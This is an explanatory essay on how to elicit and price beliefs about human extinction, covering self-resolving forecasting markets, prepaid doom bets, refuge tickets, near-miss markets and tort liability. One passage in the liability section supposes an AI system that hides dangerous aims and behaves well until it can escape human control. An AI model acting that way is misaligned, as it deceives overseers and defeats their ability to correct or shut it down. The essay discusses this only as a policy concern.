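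Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know, and reports a probability once. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. To get an average of 40 forecasters paid by score and ten paid a flat fee, the organiser would set that chance at 1 in 50.

When the market closes, the final forecast stands in for the truth. Call it r, and suppose that a forecaster changed the market's estimate from q₀ to q. Their payment is

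r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

A forecaster is usually paid for how much they improved the logarithmic score, averaged as if the final forecast were the true probability. This averaged score is the negative cross-entropy between the final forecast and the one being scored. If someone raises the estimate from 5% to 10% and the final forecast is 12%, they earn 0.036 units. Raising it to 12% would have earned 0.038, the maximum. If the final forecast is instead 5%, the move to 10% loses them 0.017. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because nobody comes far enough after them to judge their forecasts.

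A forecaster's best report under this rule is the average of what they expect the final forecast to be. If they are honest and others believe them, that average is the probability they themselves assign. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may expect later evidence to change the estimate, but if they expected it to rise on average, their own estimate should already be above 10%.

Forecasters might still gain by misleading later ones. Two forecasters who agree on 50% each have a penalty of 0.69 before any comparison with the previous estimate, while two who agree on 99% each have a penalty of only 0.06. A forecaster could therefore benefit from exaggerating if it makes the final forecaster more certain. This is why Srinivasan and colleagues require a gap between each forecaster and their judge. Everyone who arrives in between brings new information, which gradually outweighs the exaggeration.

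Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium depends on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are perfectly rational and care only about their average payment, and they all know this about each other.
- They would all give the same probability if they had the same information.
- Different private information always leads to a different probability, so others can work out what a forecaster knows from what they report.
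- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing further about another's.
- Everyone's information is worth at least some minimum amount, and nobody's is close to decisive.

All but the last of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. The design also removes one easy way to cheat. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns anything beyond the flat fees.

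The required gap depends on how much each person knows. If each extra forecaster cuts the limit on an earlier one's influence by 10%, 44 of them reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. If each one cuts it by only 1%, it takes 459. Evidence about extinction is thin, so a market on it might need many forecasters who each know something the others do not.

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design on people, and they called for experiments. Researchers have done some testing of a simpler kind of self-resolving market, which pays traders according to its own closing price. The risk is that traders will ignore the question and guess what other traders will guess. In *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) suspected that traders would answer the question anyway, because it is the one thing they all have in common.

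They tested this with six people and ten imaginary urns of black and white balls. For each urn, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share of black balls, and the other three in a self-resolving market, which paid according to its own closing price. Both groups saw the colours of the same five balls, one a minute, and the markets closed at a random moment one to two minutes after the last ball. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones.

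Nearly all of that difference comes from one urn with 28% black balls, where the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%. Without that urn, the averages are about 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that twenty markets are too few to show whether the two kinds generally behave alike. Two of the six traders could not clearly explain how the payments differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged traders to answer the question.

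Ahlstrom-Vij's larger comparison, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, again favoured the idea. Lehmann is not convinced, because so few participants passed a test on the rules. People who think they are in an ordinary market will naturally trade as if they were.

### Bayesian truth serum

Under Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn rewards for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say that extinction this century is more likely than 1 in 20, and the typical expert predicted that only 20% would say so, those who said it earn a bonus. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each person should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion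 is.

The method needs a large group with a shared starting point, and it works only for questions with a fixed list of answers. It is also hard to explain, so most experimenters have just told people that honesty will earn them the most. In one experiment Lehmann describes, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Those told that honesty would earn them the most said 47%, which is close to the real figure. But this mostly shows that people believe what experimenters tell them. The claim is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold, which nobody can promise in advance.

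### When the crowd is divided, wrong or dishonest

All these methods compare a forecaster with other people, so they can only be as good as those people's judgement. This is a serious weakness for extinction, where even well-informed people can stay far apart, as the sceptics (0.1%) and the concerned group (25%) did in the eight-week project on AI. Suppose a self-resolving market drew forecasters equally from two such camps, and the last forecaster, who was paid a flat fee, honestly reported either 0.1% or 25%. The average final forecast would be about 12.5%, so everyone else would do best by reporting that number, even though nobody in either camp believed it.

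The market's second assumption, that people with the same information would agree, excludes this case. Reciprocal scoring also excludes it by assuming that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

Forecasters could also settle on a number that has little to do with their own research. People trading on extinction can look up Ord's estimate of one in six or the tournament's medians, and may reasonably guess that others will too, whereas people trading on an urn have only the balls to go on.

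Later forecasters are good judges of earlier ones only if they know more. That could be true of AI if evidence builds up gradually, for example about how quickly systems improve and how well people control them. A forecaster in 2026 would then have good reason to think hard about what people will believe in 2030. But if a system could overpower humanity with little warning, there would be no later forecaster to reward the person who saw it coming, so a market that relied on later forecasters would tend to leave out sudden disasters.

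Manipulation is easier too. In an ordinary market, people who know better can profit by betting against a manipulator, because the outcome will eventually prove them right. If the closing price decides the payments, they have no such guarantee, and a manipulator with enough money may be able to set the price. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues is safer because the market closes at a random moment and only the last forecast decides the payments. If five of 50 forecasters are manipulators, there is roughly a one in ten chance that one of them comes last. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, or ending with a group of trusted people. Either would help, but to choose the group, the organiser would have to decide whose opinion on extinction to trust, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

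Experimental evidence suggests that people will rig a scheme like this if they can. Lehmann describes a 2014 study by Xi Alice Gao and others in which players saw a private signal, reported it, and earned money based on how their report compared with another player's. Over many rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. However, the game was unusually easy to rig and telling the truth took no work, so the reward had little chance to do any good.

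The best evidence in favour comes from a task that took work. Aurélien Baillon and others asked people which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and let them do tedious extra tasks to see more marbles. People whose pay depended on other people's answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people betting on the real answer. Seeing more marbles made people more accurate. In another study, however, a very similar scheme made no difference to honesty. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is still too weak to recommend them, and suspects that simpler methods would do better because people would understand them.

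### Do good predictors of other people see less risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

These participants may have better judgement, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight. Predicting other people takes some of the same skills as predicting events, such as setting aside one's own hopes and fears. Researchers have also tried to identify good forecasters in two past tournaments by how close each person's forecasts were to the crowd's combined forecast. According to Lehmann, this worked extremely well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and nobody has explained why.

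The other reading is that people with low estimates had an easier task, because people tend to assume that others think as they do and the median forecasts of extinction were low. Someone who put the risk from AI at 0.5% and assumed that others agreed would be close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Someone at 25% who assumed that others were half as worried would guess 12.5%, far above even the AI experts' median of 3%. If most participants had been very worried, the same habit would have made the worried ones look like the better judges. Someone who misjudges what others believe may also still be right about the danger.

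The second reading seems more likely. If good judgement led people to low estimates, the participants with better short-run records should also have been less worried, but they were not noticeably so. A better test would use subjects on which the participants most worried about extinction hold ordinary opinions, such as the price of hydrogen. If they predict other people's answers well on those subjects, their trouble predicting answers about extinction comes from holding an unusual view and isn't a sign of poor judgement.

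## Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

The man who bet on the end of the world in 1999 could not have spent his winnings if he had been right, but a prepaid bet would have given him the money beforehand. In a prepaid bet, the person who expects humanity to survive pays now, and the person who expects extinction pays back a larger sum if people are still around at an agreed date. Several people have made these bets with real money.

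### Three real bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, suggested a version of such a bet in 2007. If one person expects the end in 2020 and another in 2030, the second pays the first a fixed sum every year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the first pays back twice that sum every year until 2030. The economist Garett Jones described a simpler form in 2012. In the example from *[link] Betting on bad futures*, Alice expects the world to end in a year, so Bob gives her the money today. If the world survives, she returns it with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

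In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky, whose fears he considered fanciful. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI has not ended the world before the start of 1 January 2030, Greenwich time.

Most of the bet's terms define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe the money even if AI killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. The two agreed to ignore the possibility that everyone is living in a simulation, or that an AI is tricking people into thinking nothing has happened. If either of them dies, their heirs take over the bet. Caplan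 would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because the winner couldn't collect if everyone were dead.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI to kill everyone soon. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in April 2026. Colbourn owes him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

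Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Grilo chose The Humane League, an animal charity.

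### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the world ends before the repayment date, n the number of years until then, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Caplan could have invested the $100 instead, so a payment in the future has to be divided by (1 + r)ⁿ to find what it is worth today. The 2017 bet is fair when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)ⁿ

The optimist gains on average if the true probability is below the p that solves this equation, and the pessimist gains if it is above.

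The 2017 bet lasts 13 years. If the real interest rate is zero, the break-even probability is 50%. At 2% a year, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017, and the break-even probability falls to 35%. At about 5.5% a year, $100 would double by 2030 without any bet, and the break-even probability is zero. This is why Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humans survive | Years | Equivalent real interest rate | Break-even p at r = 2% | Break-even p at r = 5% |
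|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 40% |

Caplan argues that pessimists should find the bet more attractive in 2026 than in 2017, because AI has improved faster than most people expected. But the pessimist now has less than four years to be right, and still has to pay back double. With a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky breaks even if the annual hazard averages 3.3%, while Colbourn needs it to average about 15%. A pessimist whose estimate of the hazard had tripled since 2017 could sensibly have taken the first bet and refused the second.

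When Colbourn made the 2024 bet, they thought there was roughly an even chance that everyone would be dead before the money was due. At those odds, the expected repayment equals the €10,000 that Grilo paid, and its present value is lower because of the delay. Colbourn also thought €10,000 would do much more good for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028, and hoped to more than double their own investments if the world survived.

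The formula assumes the loser pays. One reader of Caplan's post thought the most important question was whether both sides, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. If s is the probability that the pessimist pays, given that humanity survives, the formula has to multiply the repayment by s as well as 1 − p.

Grilo's calculation shows that, financially, the bet depended almost entirely on whether Colbourn was trustworthy. Grilo's savings were in shares, which might earn 5% a year after inflation and so grow by 20% over the period. To do better than that, Grilo needed to get back at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and expected to get 90%. That 10% shortfall is more than 250,000 times Grilo's estimate of the risk of extinction over the same period.

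Security for the debt would reduce this worry, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If a pessimist has to lock away €20,000 to guarantee the repayment of €10,000, they would do better to spend the €20,000. A house is more suitable because the borrower can go on living in it, as someone pointed out in the discussion of *[link] Betting on bad futures*. Colbourn looked into this and heard that a court probably would not enforce such a contract. Cryptocurrency contracts can be self-enforcing, but the borrower has to lock up far more than the debt in case prices fall. Colbourn had offered to bet as much as $250,000, but the difficulty of guaranteeing payment held up talks with other people.

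### Is it only a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner doubted that the bet was more than borrowing and asked, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" *Doom loans* makes the same point by listing the payments. The pessimist gets $100 today and pays $200 in ten years, just as a borrower would. In the discussion of Jones's proposal at Econlib (2012), a reader had already remarked that someone who expects the world to end just needs debt with a long enough term.

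If the bet is a loan, the pessimist should compare it with other loans. At an ordinary interest rate of 6%, which includes inflation, a $100 bank loan would have grown to $213.29 after 13 years. Yudkowsky agreed to pay $200 adjusted for inflation, which would be about $259 in 2030 if inflation averaged 2% a year, so the bank loan would have been about $45 cheaper. One person in an online discussion of the 2017 bet also used the 6% rate but didn't adjust the $200 for inflation, which made the bank loan seem slightly more expensive than the bet.

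The comparison also shows that two people can both gain from such a bet without disagreeing about extinction. Suppose savers earn 2% and banks charge borrowers 6%, both after inflation. If one person lends to another directly at 4%, both do better than they would at the bank, even if both are sure that humanity will survive. If the optimist asks for more than 6%, the pessimist can borrow more cheaply from the bank.

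A bet at a higher rate makes sense only when someone can't borrow enough from banks. Grilo argued that a pessimist should take bank loans until further loans become as expensive as the bets on offer, and then use both. Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan because he had assets but no stable income. The only loans available to him used cryptocurrency as security, at about 10% interest, and the lender could demand more security if the cryptocurrency's price fell. A bet at 21% a year is less strange for someone in that position.

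Sumner accepted that the 2017 bet was worthwhile if its purpose was to put two well-known people on record. Publicity also mattered to Colbourn, who wanted to show how seriously they took the danger and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed it completely. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them on whether the program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. More whimsically, Yudkowsky then proposed to use Caplan's perfect betting record by having Caplan bet that the world would survive, but warned readers of Caplan's post not to treat the bet as a firm statement of belief.

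Another reader of that post described a bet with Yudkowsky that is harder to dismiss as a loan. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. No lender would expect a hundredfold return, and Yudkowsky owes nothing unless both conditions are met. Ignoring interest, he comes out ahead on average if the chance of that is below 1%. But the chance could be that low either because such AI would almost certainly kill everyone or because nobody is likely to build it, and the odds still don't separate these two explanations.

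### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan has never met anyone worried about AI who said they were borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thinks such people obviously would if they took their own view seriously. *Betting on AI risk* attributes a similar challenge to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why people with such strong beliefs don't act on them in the markets.

The more pessimistic someone is about extinction, the more they should borrow. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction within five years, and can borrow at a rate that adds 20% to the debt over that time. If they borrow a dollar now, they have a 70% chance of having to repay $1.20, so the expected cost is 84 cents. Assume also, as economists often do for simplicity, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who already spends twice as much. This person should then borrow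 until their yearly spending after the five years would be 84% of their yearly spending during them. They would spend about 19% more per year before the deadline than after it, which is a noticeable but modest difference.

If the same person thought extinction 90% likely, the expected cost of borrowing a dollar would be only 12 cents, and they should spend more than eight times as much per year before the date as after it. So Caplan's argument has some force against people who claim to be nearly certain that extinction is imminent, but very little against people who think the risk is 10% or 30%, most of whom expect to be alive when the debt is due.

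A loan helps a pessimist only if the world ends before they have to repay it. The worried participants in the eight-week project on AI forecast a catastrophe by 2100, and few people can borrow for that long.

Lenders have their own reasons to refuse. According to a comment on *[link] Betting on bad futures*, believing in doom next year is evidence that a person is a poor credit risk. If Alice is sure that the world will end next year, Bob should expect her to have spent everything by then. She could work to pay off the debt, but she could also go bankrupt.

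Some pessimists also say that they have little use for more money. One who took part in the online discussion of the 2017 bet did not need more to continue their research, and thought that only a very large sum would help them do much more good. Others want money to prevent the catastrophe, as Colbourn did, so Caplan's picture of people enjoying their final years does not describe them. But they do have a reason to borrow, so only pessimists who think that money would achieve little can reply that they have little use for it.

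A few people seem to live as though they expect a short future. A reader of *Betting on AI risk* had come across people who proudly save nothing for retirement because of AI, but added that inventing excuses not to save is "a time-honored activity". Fox adds in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that not saving is also sensible for someone who expects AI to bring a utopia in which savings no longer matter. A person's bank balance is therefore weak evidence of what they believe about extinction. The evidence is strongest when someone claims to be almost sure that the end is a few years away, could easily borrow, and would enjoy the money.

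Pessimists could trade shares instead of borrowing. Some answer Cowen's challenge by pointing out that they bought shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, and got rich. *Betting on AI risk* objects that this is a bet on AI becoming important, whether or not it is deadly. A pessimist could also buy contracts that pay out if share prices fall, hoping that other people will become frightened before the end. This works only if the fear spreads before the pessimist runs out of money, and early enough to leave time to spend the profits. The essay begins by doubting the claim that pessimists cannot bet, but ends by agreeing that someone who expects no warning has nothing useful to buy.

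### Tickets to a refuge

A market in extinction needs something people can buy now that keeps its value until very near the end. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes tickets to a refuge hidden in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and the refuge would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket would entitle an amateur to a place for a particular period. People could buy and trade tickets years ahead, and if traders came to think a disaster was likely in a given month, the price of tickets for that month should rise.

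Ticket prices would also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to disaster, such as interest rates and the state of the local economy. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that offers an equally basic life but little protection. The resort might be a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug underneath it. He measures danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket.

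For example, suppose a resort ticket for a given month costs $500, and a place in the refuge during a disaster would be worth $1 million to the ticket holder. Traders think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that month and, if one happened, only an even chance that the holder would arrive in time and the staff would let them in. The protection is then worth $1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = $500, so the refuge ticket should cost $1,000, twice the price of a resort ticket.

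In practice, nobody would know the $1 million or the even chance, so the ratio alone could not reveal the probability of a disaster. It would be more useful for comparing policies. Hanson suggests issuing tickets that are valid only if a government begins some programme, such as an attempt to cool the climate. Suppose those refuge tickets cost two resort tickets, while refuge tickets valid only if the programme does not go ahead cost three. The protection is then worth one resort ticket with the programme and two without it, which suggests that traders think the programme would halve the risk. The unknown quantities cancel if they are the same in both cases. Similarly, Hanson argues that the danger of staff turning ticket holders away distorts the comparison only if traders expect that danger to depend on the policy.

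Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that can keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales would not cover the cost of the whole scheme, so somebody would have to subsidise it for the information and for the better chance that some people would survive a disaster.

The main weakness of refuge tickets is that they are informative only about disasters that people in a refuge can survive. *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* (2011) gives the example of an underground bomb shelter in a flood. A danger that would kill everyone in the refuge as surely as everyone in the resort adds nothing to the ratio, however likely it is. Vacuum decay is the clearest case. The tickets are more promising for a plague or a nuclear winter, because a refuge might save the people inside while almost everyone else died. Fox adds that ticket holders need enough time to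 reach the refuge, and that people must still respect the tickets when the holders arrive. A reader of *Refuge Markets* predicted that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets.

### Bets on later bets

Fox suggests betting now on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Suppose that in 2026 the market price of a contract implies a 5% risk from AI, and a trader expects the evidence to raise that to 20% by 2030. The trader can buy now, sell in 2030 at four times the price and have some years to spend the money. A reader of Fox's essay proposed a simpler version for a different dispute about AI. In 2040, the two sides would ask twenty younger people, whose judgement they already respect, which side was right.

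Traders in 2030 have no more chance of collecting after extinction than traders in 2026. Like the self-resolving markets described earlier, the method replaces the outcome with people's opinions of it and misses dangers that give little warning. *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* considers a market on whether people facing imminent extinction would say they had seen it coming. Such a market could pay out before everyone died, but the winners might have only a few days to spend the money, which is not much better than never getting it.

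Fox and Hanson have made their own bet, on which kind of artificial intelligence will first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if that AI derives from copies of human brains, and Fox wins otherwise. The loser will owe whatever $3,000 invested in a broad share fund at the time of the bet is worth by then. The bet may come due in a very strange world, and they agreed to cancel it if its terms no longer make sense. It can work because it depends on which kind of AI arrives rather than on whether anyone survives.

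### Who finds out that they were wrong

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that the main problem with these markets is that people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. Those who overestimate it and bet accordingly lose money year after year, until they change their minds or go broke. He considers it a lesser problem that the dead cannot collect their winnings, because refuge tickets might solve that, and many disasters would leave survivors or take some time to kill everyone.

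This effect is strong even for a catastrophe that leaves survivors and a working market. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 200 a year, and every year people can trade a ticket that pays $10,000 if the catastrophe happens. At that risk, the ticket is worth $50. One trader knows the true risk and buys a ticket every year for $20 from a seller who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 and so values the ticket at $1. There is an 86% chance that no catastrophe happens in 30 years. In that case the buyer loses $600 to the seller, and anyone judging the two by their profits would trust the seller, whose estimate was fifty times too low.

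Someone who bets against human extinction never has to pay out. According to a comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, people on one forecasting site have explained their bets against extinction from AI as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

Sellers can also spread their risk more easily than buyers. A trader who sells tickets on many unlikely disasters collects a steady income and can absorb an occasional loss. A buyer has to pay for a ticket every year while waiting for a single large payout, which may take decades or never come, so even buyers who are right will tend to keep their bets small.

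Armstrong's remedy is a market in near misses, where people could bet on whether a large meteor will pass between the Earth and the Moon, whether countries with nuclear weapons will fight a conventional war, or how many accidents will happen at nuclear plants and biological laboratories. These events are survivable and happen repeatedly, so traders would learn whether they had put the risk too high or too low. If one kind of near miss happens in one year out of five on average, someone who puts the risk fifty times too low has only about a 1 in 800 chance of going 30 years without seeing one.

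People can already bet on ordinary disasters. Pietruska reports in *Catastrophe markets* that the online exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket offer bets on hurricanes, very large earthquakes and whether 2026 will be the hottest year on record. A market in near misses would need clear definitions, which are easier to write for meteors than for wars. The Cuban Missile Crisis surely counts as a near miss, and most people would say the same of the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report what looked like an American missile attack. But the public learned about Petrov only years later, and a government that nearly released an engineered disease might never admit it. Nobody has a good list of near misses for AI.

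A bet on a small disaster also gives the bettor a reason to cause one. Several people raised this worry in response to Fox's essay. Others replied that financial markets already create the same temptation, since anyone could bet on the oil price and then blow up a pipeline, and that criminals have rarely done this. The worry is more serious for near misses than for extinction, because a laboratory worker could arrange a minor leak for money, but nobody would destroy the world for it.

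Someone would still have to guess how many near misses occur for each catastrophe to turn them into a probability of extinction. One reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested borrowing a figure from other fields, where there are typically between 100 and 400 near misses for every accident. The top of that range is four times the bottom, and there is no particular reason why a figure from ordinary accidents should apply to disasters that nobody has experienced.

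### Insurance

Insurance has the same fault as an ordinary bet. A company that sold policies against human extinction would collect premiums every year and never pay a claim, because nobody would be left to make or pay one. It could profit at any price above its costs, and no sensible customer would buy the policy, so nobody could infer the risk from the premium.

Insurance against a catastrophe with survivors can have a milder version of this problem. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, so its owners have little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times or a thousand times that amount. *Betting on AI risk* considers a catastrophe bond for AI. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is already set aside, the buyer doesn't have to worry about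 the insurer going bankrupt. But the bond still has to define the disaster, and somebody has to be alive to receive the payment, so it could cover an AI system that crippled the banks but not one that killed everyone.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can make companies more careful by forcing them to pay for the harm they cause. This matters for AI because developers and their customers get most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk. In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Weil (2024) thinks that liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy, but accepts that it fails when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, because the company would be bankrupt or no court would be left. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from these cases.

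Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, much as a prepaid bet does. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system with dangerous aims of its own that reveals them while it can do only limited damage, so people can reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that happened, giving the developer no reason to worry about the worse case.

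Suppose, for example, that releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near miss. If a court values each life at $10 million, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. The developer would pay punitive damages only after a near miss, so the court would have to set them at $10 billion to match that expected harm, which a large company could pay.

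Now suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The expected harm rises to $80 billion and the punitive damages to $80 trillion, which no company could pay. If near misses happened in one case in ten instead of one in 1,000, the damages would fall to $800 billion, which only the largest companies could pay. The method therefore works best when near misses are common and the possible catastrophe falls well short of extinction. Weil adds that the method does nothing about dangers that are unlikely to give warning. It also does little to restrain governments, which can often exempt themselves from liability.

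Requiring developers to buy insurance before releasing a system might close part of the gap. By February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil, the proposal combined punitive damages, insurance requirements that grow with a system's dangerous abilities, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. An insurer that might have to pay for a near miss has a reason to inspect the system beforehand. But insurers also have limited money, so they could not cover damages that run to trillions.

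Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, they could train a system to avoid the small, embarrassing failures that end up in court, but do nothing about how it would act if it had the chance to take control. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a real danger. Weil would therefore set high punitive damages for a small harm only if the measures that prevent that kind of harm would also greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and low damages otherwise.

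A court that followed this advice would have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been and how much a given precaution would have reduced that likelihood. Judges and juries would get those figures from expert witnesses, who would presumably disagree as widely as the participants in the 2022 tournament did.

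## Do betting odds show what a person believes about extinction?

Prepaid bets avoid the problem that nobody can collect after extinction, but their terms also depend on interest rates and on whether the loser will pay. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event more simply, as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. But the price of a ticket on human extinction would not show what the person believed, even if the seller were certain to pay.

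### What the Dutch book theorem proves

The Dutch book theorem concerns a person who names prices for several tickets, each paying £1 if a particular event happens, and lets an opponent decide how many of each to buy or sell at those prices. The prices obey the laws of probability if none is negative, a ticket on something certain costs £1, and a ticket on "A or B" costs as much as separate tickets on A and B whenever A and B cannot both happen. If the prices break any of these laws, the opponent can choose trades that lose the person money whatever happens, as with the horses priced at 40p, 30p and 60p. If the prices obey all the laws, no finite set of trades can guarantee a loss, and philosophers call the prices coherent.

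The second half can be proved by treating the prices as probabilities and calculating the person's average gain from any set of trades. Each ticket costs its average payout, so every trade has an average gain of zero, and so does the whole set. A set that lost money in every outcome would have an average gain below zero, so no such set exists.

Inferring a person's beliefs from their betting prices requires a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives one version, that someone with a degree of belief q in a claim will accept either side of a bet that costs q times the stake. The Dutch book theorem doesn't support this assumption, because a person could think extinction this century 30% likely, price the extinction ticket at zero and the survival ticket at £1, and still be safe from a Dutch book.

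### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave an example in which one person's coherent prices suggest two different sets of beliefs. On the day the bets pay out, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. Three tickets each pay $1 in a different one of these cases. The person would pay the same for each ticket, so they seem to give each case a probability of 1/3.

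Suppose the tickets pay 1,500 yen instead. That prize is worth $15 in the first case, $12 in the second and $10 in the third, so the same person would pay $5, $4 and $3.33 for the three tickets. Together the tickets guarantee 1,500 yen and cost $12.33. The first ticket makes up 15/37 of that total, so someone who looked only at the yen bets would infer that the person gives the first case a probability of 15/37.

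| A dollar is worth | 1,500 yen is worth | Price of the 1,500-yen ticket | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | $15 | $5.00 | 1/3 | 15/37 |
| 125 yen | $12 | $4.00 | 1/3 | 12/37 |
| 150 yen | $10 | $3.33 | 1/3 | 10/37 |

The person's beliefs have stayed the same. An opponent cannot exploit the difference between the prices, because they all follow from the same preferences.

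If a dollar is equally valuable to the person in all three cases, their credences are 1/3 each. If a yen is equally valuable in all three, their credences are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37. The first description probably fits someone who lives in Chicago better, and the second someone who lives in Tokyo, but an observer can't tell from the bets alone which one fits. Both sets of credences may be wrong for someone who lives in Paris. Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the same sum of money is worth more to a person in one outcome than in another.

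### Any probability will fit

The problem is not limited to currencies. Suppose someone's choices between bets fit a probability p(s) for each possible outcome s and a value u(x) for each prize x. Pick any other probabilities q(s) that give zero to the same outcomes as p does. Then, for each outcome that has a positive probability,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

So a person with probabilities q, who valued prizes p(s)/q(s) times as much in each state s, would give each bet the same expected value as a person with probabilities p, and would make the same choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of someone who seems to think two outcomes equally likely. Their choices fit just as well with probabilities of one third and two thirds, if prizes are worth twice as much to them in the first outcome.

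If a person cares which prize they get in some outcome, an observer can still infer that they think the outcome is possible. According to Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, this is the only safe conclusion.

Scoring rules have the same problem, because choosing a forecast amounts to choosing a bet. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that even someone who maximises their average payment will report their true credence under the Brier score only if money is worth the same to them in every outcome.

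The distortion can be large. Let p be a person's credence in a catastrophe, and let k be the worth of an extra pound to them after the catastrophe, divided by its worth if there is none. They will bet like someone with a credence of

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and no such distortion. Suppose p is 10%. If there would be little to buy after the catastrophe, so that k is 0.1, they will bet as though the probability were about 1.1%. If the catastrophe would leave them desperate for money, so that k is 10, they will bet as though it were 53%. The forecaster who reported 0.18 instead of 0.3, because they expected only an even chance of surviving to be scored, was in the same position with k at 0.5.

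### When money is worthless

For extinction, k is zero. A ticket that pays only if everyone dies is worth p × 0 = 0 for every value of p, so neither someone who thinks extinction very likely nor someone who thinks it impossible will pay anything for it. In this most extreme case of the rescaling result, even the one safe conclusion is lost, because the bettor's choices fit any probability of extinction short of certainty, including zero. The prices of shares and bonds have a similar problem.

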